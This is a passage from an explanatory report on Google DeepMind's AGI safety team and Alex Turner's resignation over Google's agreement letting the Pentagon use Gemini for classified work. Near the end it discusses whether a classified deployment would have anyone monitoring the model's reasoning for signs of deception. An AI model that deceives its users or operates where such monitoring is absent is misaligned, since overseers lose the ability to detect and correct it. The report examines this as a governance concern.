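Google's AGI safety team has lasted much longer than OpenAI's. It existed before Dragan arrived and was still at DeepMind in August 2026, after she had taken on a new role and Hassabis had stepped aside. Its survival is better evidence of support than OpenAI's promise was.

The comparison has limits, however. OpenAI's team fell apart after an unusual fight over who controlled the company, and Google has had no equivalent crisis. Dragan's organization also trained current Gemini models, so Google could not close it without finding other people to do that work. But Google could still shrink the organization's AGI research, and outsiders might not notice.

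### Alex Turner's resignation

In 2026 Alex Turner, a member of the AGI safety team who had worked on activation steering, tried to influence a decision that mattered a great deal to Google. He opposed an agreement to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use Gemini for classified work. He left Google DeepMind on 9 June. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates reports of his resignation to 15 July.

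Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a campaign he began in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department responsible. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and Turner tried to stop Google from accepting similar demands.

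Turner organized a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which about 250 employees signed. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, but Turner also wanted him to threaten to resign if Google made its own deal. The two had lunch in March, and Turner reports only that Dean did not take up his idea of leading a review body for military contracts.

That body was part of a 25-page proposal. Turner suggested two limits on government use of Google's AI:

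- People would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force.
- Agencies could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people they were not already investigating.

Under the proposal Turner sent to Hassabis on 1 April, seven senior employees would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule them, but would have to disclose this to Google's AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy employees assess the proposal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says that more junior staff reviewed it, but the two senior employees never gave him an answer.

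Google signed the agreement on 27 April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that, hours earlier, more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to refuse. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, said he was "incredibly ashamed".

Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a news report that Turner quotes. It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner argues that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

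Google has made no known public reply to Turner's resignation. Turner quotes management as saying that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis had defended military work in an earlier interview, saying that the world had become more dangerous and Google needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed" about Google's principles, although in 2025 he had co-authored the announcement of a revision that removed their bans on weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

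Turner's account has gaps. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers can't check his descriptions of them. He also infers from the agreement's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave, but Google could have ignored such a threat. Dean left in August to start a company, and Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the agreement.

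The episode is good evidence that objections from employees, including a safety researcher, did not win binding limits on a major government contract. It is weaker evidence about the safety teams' influence. Turner acted for himself and does not mention Dragan or Shah, and nothing suggests that Google had made either of them responsible for military contracts. They might have had considerable influence over Gemini's training without any say over its customers.

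But the agreement could affect their work. Gemini Safety helps build protections that Google may now have to adjust for the Pentagon. Turner also argues that a classified network would not, by default, have people trained to read the model's reasoning for signs of deception. This monitoring is one of ASAT's main defences against misalignment. He is guessing about how Google will supply the model, and the Pentagon could train its own monitors, but Google's safety researchers would have little opportunity to check.

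Google did withdraw from one military project in February of that year, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It left after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. Google's internal reviews could therefore affect a valuable project, but it is unclear whether anyone from Dragan's organization took part in this one.
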